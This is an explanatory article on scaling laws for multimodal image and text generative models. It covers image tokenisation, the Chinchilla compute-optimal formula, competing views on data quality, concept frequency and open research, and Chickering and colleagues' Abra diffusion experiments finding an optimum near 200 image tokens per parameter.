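# Limits to scaling generative models on images and text, and what data quality and open research contribute

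## What multimodal generative models are and what a scaling law says

A multimodal generative model is a neural network that handles more than one kind of data and produces at least one of them. Models of images and text include programs that draw a picture from a written description, assistants that answer questions about a photograph, and single models that do both. Nearly all of them are transformers, the kind of network used in chatbots. Developers train a transformer on a very large collection of examples, adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside the network, often billions of them) so that it predicts the examples better. The loss measures how much error remains in these predictions.

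Developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more data. Both increase compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes. Researchers disagree about how long this can continue, and much of the disagreement is about scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of its training data. To interpret these formulas, it helps to know how the amount of data is measured for images.

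### How an image becomes tokens

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. Images have no ready-made units, so designers have to choose them.

The simplest way to turn an image into tokens is to cut it into squares. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) resizes each image to 224×224 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14×14 pixels. That gives 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 tokens. A single linear layer then turns each patch's pixel values into a list of numbers as long as the one that represents a text token.

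Image generators more often work on a compressed version of the picture. An autoencoder consists of two networks, an encoder that shrinks the image to a small grid of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the grid. *Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from Luma AI, uses an encoder that reduces each 512×512-pixel image to a 64×64 grid. Folding every 2×2 block of cells into one leaves a 32×32 grid, so the transformer receives 1,024 tokens. Some designs also replace each cell with an entry from a fixed codebook, which turns the image into a string of discrete symbols, much like text. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) uses a codebook of about 131,000 symbols, the same size as its text vocabulary.

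The number of tokens in a picture is therefore a design decision. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) made every colour value of every pixel a token in some models, so a 32×32-pixel thumbnail came to 3,072 tokens. Shukor and colleagues use a twelfth as many tokens for a picture with 49 times as many pixels. For this reason, comparisons of "tokens per parameter" across image studies need some care.

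### Two training goals

In next-token prediction, the model reads a sequence in order and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the sequence. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 2.30 if it gave it one tenth. To generate, the model draws a token from its probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats. The method suits text, and it also works for images once they are converted into sequences of discrete tokens.

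Diffusion models learn to remove noise. In flow matching, the current common form, each training step mixes a clean image grid z₀ with random noise ε in a random proportion t between 0 and 1:

z_t = (1 − t)·ε + t·z₀

The model receives the mixture, the value of t and usually a caption, and predicts z₀ − ε, the direction from the noise to the image. The loss is the squared distance between the prediction and this direction. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and moves along the predicted direction in small steps (Chickering and colleagues use 50). Each step changes every token of the image, whereas a next-token predictor finishes one token before starting the next.

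*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and New York University, trains a single transformer on next-token prediction for text and flow matching for images, and adds the two losses with three times the weight on the image loss. Other multimodal models have no image loss. The models of Shukor and colleagues take in images and text but output only text. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes the same arrangement, with image patches placed between words and the loss computed only on text tokens. A falling loss in such studies means the model is getting better at using images to predict text, but it doesn't measure how well the model generates images.

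### Late fusion and native training

Late fusion joins a trained image encoder to a trained language model. Developers connect the encoder's output to the language model's input and continue training on images and text together. This saves them from training a language model from scratch. But each part has already learned its own representations, from different data and, as *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) points out, under a different objective.

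Native training trains a single model from scratch on text and images together. Tong and colleagues prefer it partly because, when a study starts from a finished language model, it is hard to tell what the multimodal training taught and what the language model had already learned.

Studies define early and late fusion differently, so a result about "early fusion" in one need not carry over to another. In Shukor and colleagues' usage, an early-fusion model feeds raw image patches straight into the transformer, while a late-fusion model first processes images with a separate vision component. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) instead defines the terms by when images enter training. Early fusion includes them from the first step, late fusion adds them to an already trained language model, and both use a pretrained image encoder. Tong and colleagues also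 use a pretrained image encoder, which they keep frozen, but they train the transformer from scratch.

### The law and its cost

The most widely used scaling law comes from work on text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind and fitted their final losses with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of training.
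- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the irreducible loss, a floor that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data.
- A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size. A sets how large this term is, and α how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss due to limited training data, with B and β in the corresponding roles.

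The last two terms together are the reducible loss. Researchers find the values of E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to finished training runs.

In next-token prediction, the floor can be read as the unpredictability of text, since even a perfect predictor would often be unsure of the next word. Diffusion models have a floor because many clean images could have produced the same noisy one. The best any model can do is predict their average, and the spread around that average stays in the loss. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) derives this floor exactly. It depends on the dataset and the noise settings, not on the network. Xu and colleagues estimated the floor directly from the data and subtracted it from the losses of diffusion models with 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The remainder followed a power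 law more closely than the raw loss did.

The cost of training is roughly

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the compute in FLOPs. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token on the way forward, and the backward pass that works out the adjustments costs about twice as much again. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens thus needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The approximation has exceptions. With a separate vision encoder, Shukor and colleagues add a second term for the encoder's own parameters and tokens. It also breaks down for models that read very long inputs, as Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law papers, note.

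Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI gave the first evidence that image models and combined image-text models follow laws of this type, a power law plus a floor. They concluded that the best model size grows as about C^0.7, where C is the compute budget, so most of any increase in compute should go to a larger model and little to more data. Later studies of text and images refined these results, mainly by finding that a considerably larger share should go to data.

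### Splitting a fixed budget

A developer with a fixed C can buy a large model with little data or a small model with a lot. The law determines which split is best. Since D = C/(6N), the loss on a given budget depends on N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the middle term falls and the last term rises, so a minimum lies somewhere in between. Setting the slope with respect to N to zero, then multiplying through by N, gives the condition at that minimum:

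α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

The two sources of reducible loss, each weighted by its exponent, have to be equal. Putting D = C/(6N) back in and solving gives the compute-optimal split:

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) is a constant. So N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)), and the two exponents add up to 1. They may look crossed, because the data exponent β governs the growth of the model. The reason is that a large β makes the data term shrink quickly. A modest amount of extra data then keeps the two sides in balance, and most of a larger budget can go into the model.

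With fitted values of α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.285, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the optimal N grows as C^0.46 and the optimal D as C^0.54. Two other methods gave nearly equal exponents, which led to the rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter for language models.

One of those other methods finds the best split without fitting the whole formula. Researchers fix a compute budget and train models of several sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allows. For example, at 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, a model with 250 million parameters gets 80 billion tokens, one with 1 billion gets 20 billion and one with 4 billion gets 5 billion. The final loss forms a U-shaped curve when plotted against model size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this shape to small models underfitting and large ones getting too few tokens. The bottom of the U is the best size for that budget. Researchers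 then repeat this at larger budgets. When the best sizes are plotted against budget on logarithmic axes, the slope of the line through them is β/(α+β).

Hoffmann and colleagues did this for nine budgets of up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. They then tested the forecast at a budget some 190 times larger, the one used to train Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. With that budget they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. This is a single comparison, but a demanding one because the budget was so far outside the original range.

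Researchers usually locate the bottom of the U by fitting a parabola, but the true curve resembles a parabola only near its minimum. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when α and β differ, the fitted minimum is offset from the real one, even in noise-free data. Under ideal sampling, the slope of the line is still correct and only its level is wrong, by 4.1% for Hoffmann's exponents when the model sizes run from a sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum. Errors are larger in real experiments. In the paper's reanalysis of published data for Llama 3, a large language model from Meta, the method overstated the best token count by about 60%, wasting 6.5% of the training budget. The waste was 10.1% in a simulation based on one of Shukor and colleagues' native multimodal models, whose exponents are further apart.

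Li and colleagues found no agreement on how many orders of magnitude beyond its own data a fitted scaling law stays accurate. Only 13 of the 51 papers they surveyed involved training a model with more than 2 billion parameters.

### Diminishing returns are part of the law

If β = 1/3, halving the data term B/D^β means doubling D^(1/3), so D has to grow 8-fold (2³). If β = 1/2, D has to grow 4-fold (2²). These values of β are close to measured ones. Khandelwal and colleagues fitted α and β at 0.34 for text and about 0.5 for images. The table uses an invented model with a floor of 2.0 and a data term of 0.4 after 10 billion tokens, and it leaves out the model-size term.

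| Data term | Total loss | Tokens needed at β = 1/3 | Tokens needed at β = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.40 | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| 0.20 | 2.20 | 80 billion | 40 billion |
| 0.10 | 2.10 | 640 billion | 160 billion |
| 0.05 | 2.05 | 5.1 trillion | 640 billion |

Every row lies exactly on the curve, so someone who had fitted the law to the first rows could have predicted the last. At β = 1/3, the last step takes nearly 4.5 trillion additional tokens and lowers the loss by 0.05, so progress appears to stop on a plot of total loss.

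Compute has to grow faster than data, because the model has to grow too. If α = β = 1/3 and each compute budget is split optimally between parameters and tokens, halving the reducible loss takes 8 times the parameters and 8 times the tokens, so 64 times the compute. If both exponents are 1/2, it takes 16 times the compute.

On logarithmic axes, the reducible loss at the best split is a straight line against compute, and a break in the law would bend that line. In practice, a break is hard to tell from ordinary flattening because the floor, E, is itself a fitted number. If E is set too high, the forecast loss levels off too early, and if it is set too low, ordinary flattening looks like a failure of the law.

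### Four meanings of "limit"

Claims that scaling has reached a limit can mean any of four things, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

The loss has a floor, E, which models can get close to when the task is small enough. Henighan and colleagues found that models with a billion parameters came within a few nats (the unit of the logarithmic loss) per image of the floor on photographs shrunk to 8×8 pixels, making them nearly perfect models of those pictures. They expected that images of a useful size would need far larger models.

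Diminishing returns set an economic limit on scaling. The loss keeps falling, but eventually the next reduction costs more than anyone will pay.

The formula describes what happens if N and D grow, but it doesn't account for shortages of data or compute that could stop them from growing. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a language model with 1 trillion parameters should train on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters on about 216 trillion. For images, repeating the same data is a poor substitute for new data. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a second pass over a set of images is worth 63% of a pass over new ones, and a fifth pass is worth 3%.

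A model's loss can fall without its abilities improving. Liew and colleagues trained vision-language models with up to 3.5 billion parameters and found that adding images late gave a lower loss on image captions than mixing them in from the start, but no corresponding gain on vision benchmarks. Diffusion models with a low loss can still produce poor pictures, so Chickering and colleagues also score the generated images. Conversely, when Henighan and colleagues further trained image-generating models to classify photographs, the larger models kept getting better at classification even at sizes where the generative loss had almost levelled off.

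## Four views of the limits to scaling

Researchers who accept the formulas above still disagree about whether a developer should next buy more computing power, gather more pictures, clean up the pictures it already has, or publish its data so that others can check its results. Their advice reflects four views of the limits to scaling.

### Scaling keeps paying

The case for continuing to scale concerns both returns and supply. On returns, Chickering and colleagues hold that text-to-image diffusion models "scale just as predictably as language models". Returns still diminish, but a developer can train a series of small models, fit a curve, and estimate how well a large model will perform before paying to train it. Language-model developers already plan their training this way.

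Chickering and colleagues report that, like the loss, quality scores for generated pictures and the amount of usable information in the model's internal representations follow regular curves. After rescaling, the loss curves of models of different sizes also nearly coincide over the course of training, so a developer can compare a run in progress with the expected curve and notice problems early.

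Tong and colleagues make the argument about supply. They describe text as "a lossy compression of reality", a human summary that leaves out much of the world's physics and geometry. They add that "high-quality text data is finite and approaching exhaustion", a point they take from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Images and video record the world more directly, and they write that "vast quantities of unlabeled video remain largely untapped".

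Tong and colleagues' argument for training on unused video also assumes that one model can learn from both video and text without getting worse at language. They attribute the apparent conflict between images and text to two design choices, captions worded unlike ordinary text and networks that divide their capacity rigidly between words and pictures. A mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, lets the model learn how to divide that capacity. They also expect general training to produce abilities that developers usually train for separately, such as predicting what a camera will see after it moves.

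If loss falls predictably, unused data are abundant and a single model can absorb them, then it makes sense to keep scaling. This argument is weakest in assuming that the abundant data are the useful data. Tong and colleagues call video without captions untapped, but in their own experiments the models needed paired images and text to learn to draw from a description or answer questions about a picture. They also found that the need for image data grows faster with model size than the need for text.

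### Web data teaches inefficiently

Researchers call a model's performance "zero-shot" when the model handles a task without any training examples made for that task. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) object to the term, arguing that web training data usually contain many examples of the objects in these tests, so the apparent generalisation comes largely from having trained on those objects.

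Their argument depends on concept frequency. A concept is an object, scene or activity that appears in a test, and its frequency is the number of training pairs in which the caption names it and the picture shows it. Across concepts, performance rises by about the same amount each time the frequency grows by the same factor:

accuracy ≈ a + b·log₁₀(f)

Here f is the frequency, and a and b are fitted constants. If b is 10 percentage points, going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds 10 points. The next 10 points require 10,000 examples in total, and the 10 after that require 100,000. The paper concludes that models need "exponentially more data to achieve linear improvements".

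A few concepts also appear extremely often on the web while most hardly appear at all, so the rare ones "are not properly learned during pretraining". Udandarao and colleagues found a similar imbalance in datasets that differed greatly in size and filtering, and attributed it to their common source, the internet.

A larger crawl is therefore a poor remedy. Doubling the crawl doubles every f, which adds b·log₁₀(2), or about 0.3b, to the accuracy on every concept. In the example above, that is 3 points for cats and 3 points for the wormsnake, one of the paper's rare concepts. The gap between them stays the same until accuracy on cats nears 100%. Rare concepts also require very large crawls. If a concept turns up once in 10 million pairs, a developer needs 10 billion pairs to collect 1,000 examples of it.

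In many image-text pairs from the web, the caption and the picture have no concept in common, so a model does not learn from them what the caption suggests. Udandarao and colleagues conclude that the field needs methods that learn from fewer examples and that dataset builders should rebalance the concepts in their data.

One objection is that common things may be easier to recognise for reasons unrelated to frequency. The authors partly answer this by showing that the pattern survived when they removed the training examples most similar to the test images, and that it also appeared in models trained on an entirely synthetic dataset with a different mix of concepts. But they mostly compare different concepts with one another, which is weaker evidence than measuring how accuracy on one concept changes as its examples multiply. They also note that larger models seem to be narrowing the gap on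 rare concepts. They tested image generators such as Stable Diffusion and versions of CLIP, which matches pictures with captions but generates neither.

### Better data before more data

Scaling laws weight all the training tokens in D equally, so a thousandth copy of a product photo adds as much to D as the first picture of a rare bird. People who work on data curation argue that developers should improve their training data before adding more.

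Gadre and colleagues built DataComp (2023) around this idea. In this benchmark, entrants keep the model and training code fixed and compete only on their choice of image-text pairs. DatologyAI, which sells data curation and so has a commercial interest in the results, applies the same principle to vision-language models in *20/20 Vision Language Models* (DatologyAI Team, 2026).

DatologyAI argues that developers of vision-language models have neglected data. They have put most of their effort into the image encoder, its connection to the language model, the handling of high-resolution images, and training after the main run, and they often describe their data only by quantity. Yet in text-only models, DatologyAI argues, better data selection has improved results for a given amount of compute as much as changes in architecture or scale have. Testing whether the same holds for images and text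 requires keeping the architecture, training recipe and compute fixed and changing only the data, so DatologyAI designed its experiment that way.

DatologyAI's method removes duplicate images and texts, filters out pairs that are malformed or carry little information, changes the proportions of the data mixture, and adds synthetic examples, some of them aimed at particular skills. The filters are meant to keep unusual but useful examples, even if that lowers average quality. The company calls curation "a high-leverage tool for building better VLMs" (vision-language models). If a small model trained on good data can perform as well as a larger one, the developer saves compute during training and every time someone uses the model.

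DatologyAI's models use late fusion, so its results don't show how much curation would help a model trained from scratch or one that generates images. The synthetic examples also make it hard to separate the effect of better data from that of more data, because some of them are new examples of the tasks that the benchmarks test. DatologyAI separately reports smaller gains on benchmarks that played no part in its curation choices.

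### Progress needs open research

The argument for openness concerns who can establish the claims above. Developers can publish a trained model's weights, training data and training recipe, but most who publish anything publish only the weights.

LAION, a non-profit group that builds open datasets, formed in reaction to OpenAI's decision not to release the code, weights or training data for DALL-E, an image generator it announced in January 2021. Volunteers set out to reproduce DALL-E, then assembled very large public collections of image-text pairs. In a statement published by Falling Walls, a science organisation in Berlin, the group says it wants anyone interested to be able to "validate the claims put forward by the others". On its blog, LAION says its LAION-5B dataset and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, gave vision research "reproducible scaling laws".

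The fitted exponents of a scaling law summarise particular training runs on particular data. Another group needs the same data and settings to check them, and has to train more models in the same way to extend them. If the data and settings are not published, the curve is hard to test, and outsiders cannot tell whether a better slope came from the architecture or the data.

Nezhurina and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, add that comparing two datasets or two models at a single size can mislead, so they compare whole curves over a wide range of compute. If several groups run experiments within the same framework, others can combine the results to find better procedures. The paper calls this "guided collective improvement". To support it, Nezhurina and colleagues release their trained models and intermediate checkpoints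 (copies saved during training).

Several research groups say that weights alone are not enough for such work, among them Stanford HAI in *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). *Project Greenhouse* (2026), an academic effort to build a fully open search system, explains why. A researcher who has the weights but not the training data can see that a model answers a question correctly, but can't tell whether it generalised or memorised the answer, and can't change the data to find out. According to the project, "these experiments are not possible with proprietary or even open-weight models."

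The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) makes the broadest case for openness in *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), arguing that an understanding of how AI works "shouldn't be locked up in a few hands". Universities and small laboratories can't rebuild large models and datasets from scratch, so without access to them fewer teams contribute and a few companies set the field's direction. As an example, Ai2 cites outside researchers who used the training data and checkpoints of its Olmo 3 language model to show that paraphrased benchmark questions can inflate apparent progress.

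Disclosure does not reliably improve with time either. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) compared successive releases of text models and found that later ones often omit training details that earlier ones included.

Udandarao and colleagues could count concepts because the datasets they studied were public. They could test only the finished models when the training data was closed. Tong and colleagues took some of their training images from an in-house collection, so outsiders can't reproduce their training mixture exactly.

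LAION and Ai2 both build open models or datasets, and Ai2's essay is partly an appeal to US policymakers. They show that outsiders can't check closed results, but not whether keeping data secret slows a company's own learning, since its staff can run any experiment they like.

### How the views fit together

Udandarao and colleagues' view is compatible with every curve that Chickering and colleagues have fitted, because the loss is an average over examples and common concepts dominate it. If a concept appears in one example in 10 million, learning it perfectly barely changes the average. The loss can therefore fall smoothly for years while thousands of rare concepts remain poorly learned.

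The word "exponentially" also makes the two positions sound further apart than they are. Under the power law, each tenfold increase in data lowers the loss by less than the one before. Under Udandarao and colleagues' formula, each tenfold increase adds the same number of accuracy points. Loss and accuracy are different scales and shouldn't be converted directly into each other, but a steady gain per tenfold increase is not an especially harsh form of diminishing returns. The pessimism comes mainly from the uneven supply of concepts, which a bigger crawl reproduces.

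Data curation is equally compatible with the scaling law. DatologyAI claims, in effect, that a model learns more from each of its curated tokens, which would change the fitted constants but not the formula. Advocates of scaling already work to improve their data. Chickering and colleagues trained on a DataComp dataset and used several vision-language models to write new captions for its images, because web captions are often poor.

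The curators agree with Udandarao and colleagues that dataset builders should correct the web's imbalance, but the two groups differ on how much that can achieve. Filtering can raise the share of wormsnake photographs in a dataset, but it can't add photographs that nobody has taken. Synthetic images might fill the gap, provided that the model generating them can already depict a wormsnake accurately. Udandarao and colleagues therefore also want models that learn more from each example, whereas DatologyAI doesn't change the learning method.

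All of these views are compatible with the case for openness. Someone can think the evidence should be public whether they believe scaling will continue for a decade or is nearly finished.

### Where they part

Four questions remain in dispute. One is whether lower loss brings wider ability, as the case for scaling requires, at least roughly. The picture-quality scores of Chickering and colleagues improve with compute, but different scores favour different splits between model size and data. Udandarao and colleagues doubt the link because an average can hide failures on rare concepts. A useful test is to track performance on those concepts as a family of models grows.

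Whether data run short depends on which data one counts. Tong and colleagues count all the images and video in the world. A developer who needs accurate captions has much less data to use, and one who needs many examples of a rare concept may have almost none. Chickering and colleagues expect developers of high-resolution image generators to run out of compute before they run out of images, because each image yields so many tokens.

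The benefit of curation also depends on whether it changes the slope of the scaling law or only its level. If each curated token is worth four ordinary ones, the developer needs a quarter as much data at every scale, but each further halving of the data term still requires multiplying the data by the same factor as without curation. If curation instead raises the exponent β, the saving grows with scale. The table compares the two cases using the invented model from the previous section, in which β = 1/3 for ordinary data.

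| Data term | Ordinary tokens needed | Curated tokens, lower level (each worth 4) | Curated tokens, steeper slope (β = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 10 billion | 2.5 billion | 10 billion |
| 0.20 | 80 billion | 20 billion | 40 billion |
| 0.10 | 640 billion | 160 billion | 160 billion |
| 0.05 | 5.1 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 640 billion |

Someone who looked only at the third row would see the same fourfold saving in both cases, which is why Nezhurina and colleagues insist on comparing whole curves. Chickering and colleagues, citing earlier work, write that the slope depends more on the data than on the architecture, so a change of slope is at least plausible. DatologyAI found gains at three model sizes but trained all three models on the same number of tokens, so its results show that the benefit holds across model sizes but give little evidence about β.

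The last question is whether secrecy slows discovery. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts two recent open-weight language models about three and six months behind the proprietary frontier. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of models that handles images and audio, acknowledges that models released with their data and recipes are further behind. These gaps measure how good the models are, and money, compute and secrecy all affect them. Better evidence would be cases in which outsiders with access to the data found something the companies had missed, or spent years rediscovering something the companies already knew.

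## How image generators improve with compute and data

The most detailed evidence that image generators improve predictably comes from the Abra models, a family of six flow-matching transformers that Chickering and colleagues trained to study this. The models have 60 million to 2 billion parameters and were trained with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOPs. For a given training budget, the loss is lowest at about 200 image tokens per parameter, roughly ten times the usual 20 or so for language models.

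### The Abra experiment

All six models were trained at a base resolution of 512×512 pixels on recaptioned web images from DataComp-1B, with some of the original captions mixed in. A separate, frozen language model encodes each caption for the transformer. Its parameters don't count towards N, and caption tokens don't count towards D.

Each model has about twice as many parameters as the one before it and was trained on twice as many images per step, for roughly 190,000 steps. Every model was therefore trained on about 400 tokens per parameter. The team deliberately exceeded the expected optimum because locating the minimum of a U-shaped curve requires measurements on both sides of it.

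A comparison between model sizes is fair only if every model trains well. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step, and its best value changes with the width of the network, so a single rate would handicap some sizes more than others. Chickering and colleagues used μP, a set of rules that rescale the learning rate and the starting values of the parameters, layer by layer, as the network widens, so that a rate tuned on a small model should also suit a large one. They checked this on the three smallest models and carried the rate over to the rest.

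They also kept the learning rate constant during training. Developers often lower it towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss further, so a checkpoint halfway through a long run has a higher loss than the end of a run half as long. With a constant rate the two are comparable, so six runs were enough to estimate the loss at every ratio of data to model size up to 400.

The raw training loss was too noisy to use because, over 10,000 steps of the 250-million-parameter run, it varied between batches by four to seven times as much as the model improved. The team instead tested a running average of each model's parameters on 100,000 evaluation images.

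### The optimum and how firm it is

For each ratio T of image tokens to parameters, Chickering and colleagues fitted a curve across the model sizes:

L = A_T·C^(−α_T) + β_T

At each compute budget C, the curve with the lowest loss had a ratio near 200, except at the smallest budgets. A constant ratio means that model size N and data D should grow at the same rate, and the fitted exponents are close to equal, at 0.495 for N and 0.505 for D. Doubling both takes four times the compute.

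The main estimate of 199 tokens per parameter excludes the smallest model as an outlier, and including it gives 186. Removing any one of the other models gives estimates between 188 and 207, and nearly every alternative fitting method gives a similar value. Noise in the evaluation matters more, and alone gives a 68% range of 180 to 270. The optimum could therefore be a third higher than 200, but it is far above 20.

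As an example, take a model with 2 billion parameters:

- At 200 tokens per parameter it needs 400 billion image tokens.
- A 512×512 image takes 1,024 tokens, so that is about 390 million images.
- Training costs about 6 × (2 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹¹) = 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a language model with 6.3 billion parameters on 126 billion tokens.

The 390 million images need not all be different. The Abra mixture held 100 million images, so the largest model had trained on each of them nearly four times by the optimum and 7.7 times by the end of its run. Chickering and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeating data harmed diffusion models less than language models. Still, using new images instead of repeats might have shifted the optimum for the two largest models, the only ones that repeated much data before reaching 200 tokens per parameter.

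### Too much data is safer than too little

A developer may want a model smaller than the optimum because it costs less to run. Chickering and colleagues measured how much this choice raises the loss by comparing models trained with the same compute. At twice the optimal number of tokens per parameter, the loss was less than 0.5% higher. For the largest of a set of language models that they reanalysed, the same overshoot raised the loss by about 4%. Below the optimal ratio, the loss rose steeply, and they call undertraining an image generator "catastrophic". They advise developers who are unsure to train a smaller model on more images.

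Offsetting even a 0.5% penalty in the total loss of the Abra models takes about 40% more compute, because on the fitted curve ten times the compute lowers that loss by only about 3%. Percentages of total loss are a poor way to compare diffusion models with language models, because the two losses measure different things and have different minimum achievable values.

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula does not explain why loss rises more steeply with too little data than with too much. If both of its exponents are 1/3, training at either half or twice the optimal ratio of data to parameters raises the reducible loss by about 0.7%. Chickering and colleagues tried to fit the formula to the Abra models, but their data did not determine its constants. The advice to err towards more data therefore rests on their measurements, not on the formula.

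### Larger pictures need more tokens but fewer images

Chickering and colleagues tested the effect of resolution by training models with 120 million to 500 million parameters at four image sizes. The last column of the table can be calculated from the two before it.

| Image size (pixels) | Tokens per image | Optimal tokens per parameter | Images for 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256×256 | 256 | 165 | 645 million |
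| 384×384 | 576 | 202 | 351 million |
| 512×512 | 1,024 | 235 | 229 million |
| 768×768 | 2,304 | 247 | 107 million |

In a larger image, each token covers a smaller part of the scene and carries less information, so the model needs more tokens in total. But the number of tokens per image grows much faster than the total needed, so the model needs only a sixth as many images. The team therefore expects compute to run short before images do.

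The individual figures are rough. The models were too small for the team to fit the growth rates, so it assumed that model and data grow equally. The estimate for 512 pixels is also 235 here, compared with 199 in the main experiment. The direction of the trend is better supported, because it also appears in a very different kind of model. Yan, Liang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, 2025) trained transformers to predict images one pixel at a time. They found that the best number of images grew more slowly with compute at 64×64 pixels than at 32×32 or 16×16.

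### Quality scores favour different splits

To judge the pictures themselves, Chickering and colleagues generated at least 25,000 images for each measurement and scored them in several standard ways:

- FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) passes real and generated images through an image-recognition network called Inception and compares the average and spread of its outputs.
- KID (Kernel Inception Distance) uses the same network but compares the outputs image by image, with a function that measures similarity.
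- CLIPScore measures how well a generated picture matches its prompt, according to CLIP.
- CMMD also compares real with generated images through a similarity function, but on CLIP's outputs.

Lower is better for all of these except CLIPScore. Two further scores, KDD and DMMD, apply the formulas of KID and CMMD to features from a third network, DINOv2, trained on unlabeled images.

Every score improved along a power law. The table gives the best split for each score, and its last column shows how that split changes with each tenfold increase in compute.

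| Score | Network behind it | Optimal tokens per parameter | Change per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | Inception | 182 | +32% |
| KID | Inception | 257 | +32% |
| CLIPScore | CLIP | 153 | −11% |
| CMMD | CLIP | 294 | −28% |
| KDD | DINOv2 | 121 | −13% |
| DMMD | DINOv2 | 133 | −26% |

As compute budgets rise, a developer who cares about FID or KID should therefore increase data faster than model size, and one who cares about CLIPScore or CMMD should increase model size faster than data. This advice is about growth rates, not starting values. CMMD, for example, has the highest optimum in the table, but that optimum falls as compute grows.

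Much of the disagreement seems to come from the networks the scores use. KID and KDD share a formula but have optima of 257 and 121. CMMD and DMMD also share a formula, but their optima are 294 and 133. The optimum rises with compute for both Inception scores and falls for the other four. A plausible reason is that each network responds to different faults in a picture, and that a larger model fixes some faults while longer training fixes others. Chickering and colleagues leave the cause open and call for research on how the scores relate to human preferences. Until that research is done, the optimum will depend partly on which score is used.

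The scores also depend on a setting called guidance. During training, the Abra models received no caption for one image in ten, so they learned to predict with and without a prompt. When generating, the sampler combines the two predictions:

v = v_without + w·(v_with − v_without)

At w = 1 this is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. A larger w exaggerates the prompt's effect, which usually makes the picture follow the prompt more closely but look less like a real photograph. The best w differs from score to score, and it fell as models grew larger and trained longer. Comparing all models at one fixed w would rank some of them wrongly, so Chickering and colleagues searched for the best w for each model and score. For most scores, w hardly affected the rate of improvement with compute.

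The team also tested what the models had learned about the content of pictures by freezing each model and training a simple classifier on its internal activations to label photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. The best ratio of tokens to parameters was much lower for classification than for generation, but it rose with compute. By extrapolation, the same ratio would be best for both at about 6 billion parameters and 5 × 10²² FLOPs, which is beyond any model in the study.

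### Earlier studies put too much into model size

Henighan and colleagues found in 2020 that the best model size grows with compute as C^0.7. Yan and colleagues attribute part of this growth to how the study estimated the final loss of short training runs. It used the loss partway through longer runs, which makes extra data look less useful than it is.

Liang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers*, fitted a scaling law to text-to-image diffusion transformers at compute budgets C from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. They found that the best model size grows as C^0.568 and the best amount of data as C^0.432. *HunyuanVideo* (2024), a report on a video generator, also fits a scaling law to text-to-image transformers.

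Liang and colleagues tested their law by extrapolating to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, 250 times their largest fitted budget. They trained the 958-million-parameter model it recommended, and both the loss and the FID were close to the forecast. This shows that loss can be forecast well beyond the fitted range. The test is weak evidence for the recommended split of compute between model size and training data, because they trained only one model size at that budget and the loss barely depends on the split near the optimum.

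The difference between the exponents matters more as compute budgets grow. Under the older law, tokens per parameter fall as C^(−0.136), so a budget 1,000 times larger would give each parameter only 39% as much data. Since the Abra optimum stays near 200, Chickering and colleagues conclude that following the older law would undertrain the largest models. They also argue that the older law's optimum for a model with 1 billion parameters, 287 tokens per parameter with text included, is too high. That argument is less secure. A 256×256 image has only 256 image tokens, so counting a caption of 256 tokens would double the Abra figure for that model size from 165 to 330. The studies' disagreement about the optimum at 1 billion parameters is therefore less clear than their disagreement about how it changes with compute.

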